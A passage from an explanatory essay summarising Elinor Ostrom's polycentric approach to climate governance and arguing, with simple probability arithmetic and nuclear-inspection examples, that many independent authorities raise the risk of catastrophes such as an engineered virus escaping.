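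*A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009), a World Bank paper by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, observes that the people climate change hurts most may be poorly represented where governments make the major decisions. She considers it legitimate to argue over who caused the emissions and who should pay, but notes that some countries may use this argument to hide their own free riding.

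Poorer countries could also lose a great deal without a global body. Many import food and could not outbid rich countries for it after a worldwide harvest failure. They have no vote in the countries that own nuclear weapons or build the most powerful AI systems, so an international body may be their only formal way to influence those countries' decisions.

### Many centres of authority

Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, recommends a "polycentric" system, which falls between a world government and states acting alone. In this system, many authorities of different sizes make their own decisions within general rules and adjust to what the others do. For example, a city, a region, a country and a treaty body might all work on the same problem.

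Ostrom found that many communities manage forests and other shared resources themselves. This disproves the usual theory of free riding, which predicts that nobody will make sacrifices for a common good until an outside authority forces them to. In a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, regular monitoring by the group had more effect on the forest's condition than the group's social ties, formal organisation or dependence on the forest. People cooperate when they trust that others are doing their share, and they can check this more easily in their own area than on the other side of the world.

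Cutting emissions also brings local benefits, such as lower fuel bills and better health, so towns and households have reasons to act before governments reach a global agreement. Different places can try different policies and copy the best. A power company in Sacramento, California, sent 35,000 customers a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours', and within six months those customers were using 2% less energy than others. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* lists further advantages, including competition between decision makers.

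Ostrom wanted local action to start without waiting for global agreements, though she did not want to abolish them. She also listed problems with local action. A factory may move to a place with weaker rules. Conflicting policies can make it hard to sell clean technology, and some countries will still free ride. Projects may also be poorly checked. In a study of 93 projects that earned credits for cutting emissions, most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge.

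Climate policy can survive many such failures, because one city's emissions add only a little to the total. An engineered virus is different, and here the arithmetic that Lerner used for backups works in reverse. If ten countries each have a 10% chance of letting a deadly virus escape:

chance that at least one virus escapes = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Having ten authorities instead of one helps when only one of them needs to succeed, but it increases the danger when a failure by any of them could cause a catastrophe. Ostrom argues that people cannot learn without trial and error. However, they may not get a second trial if the first error kills billions.

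A world authority that took charge of the same laboratories would have to close some of them or make them safer to reduce this danger. If common rules cut each country's chance of a leak from 10% to 1%, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 65% to about 10%. Governments could agree on such rules by treaty and leave each country free to add stricter ones.

Several authorities can also watch the same place. Since 1991 Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them as well. If two independent inspectorates each miss 10% of violations, together they miss only 1%. Similarly, if scientists need approval for a dangerous experiment from both their own government and an international body, the second authority can stop an experiment that the first wrongly approved. But if scientists can go ahead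 wherever any one government allows it, each additional authority makes a wrongful approval more likely.
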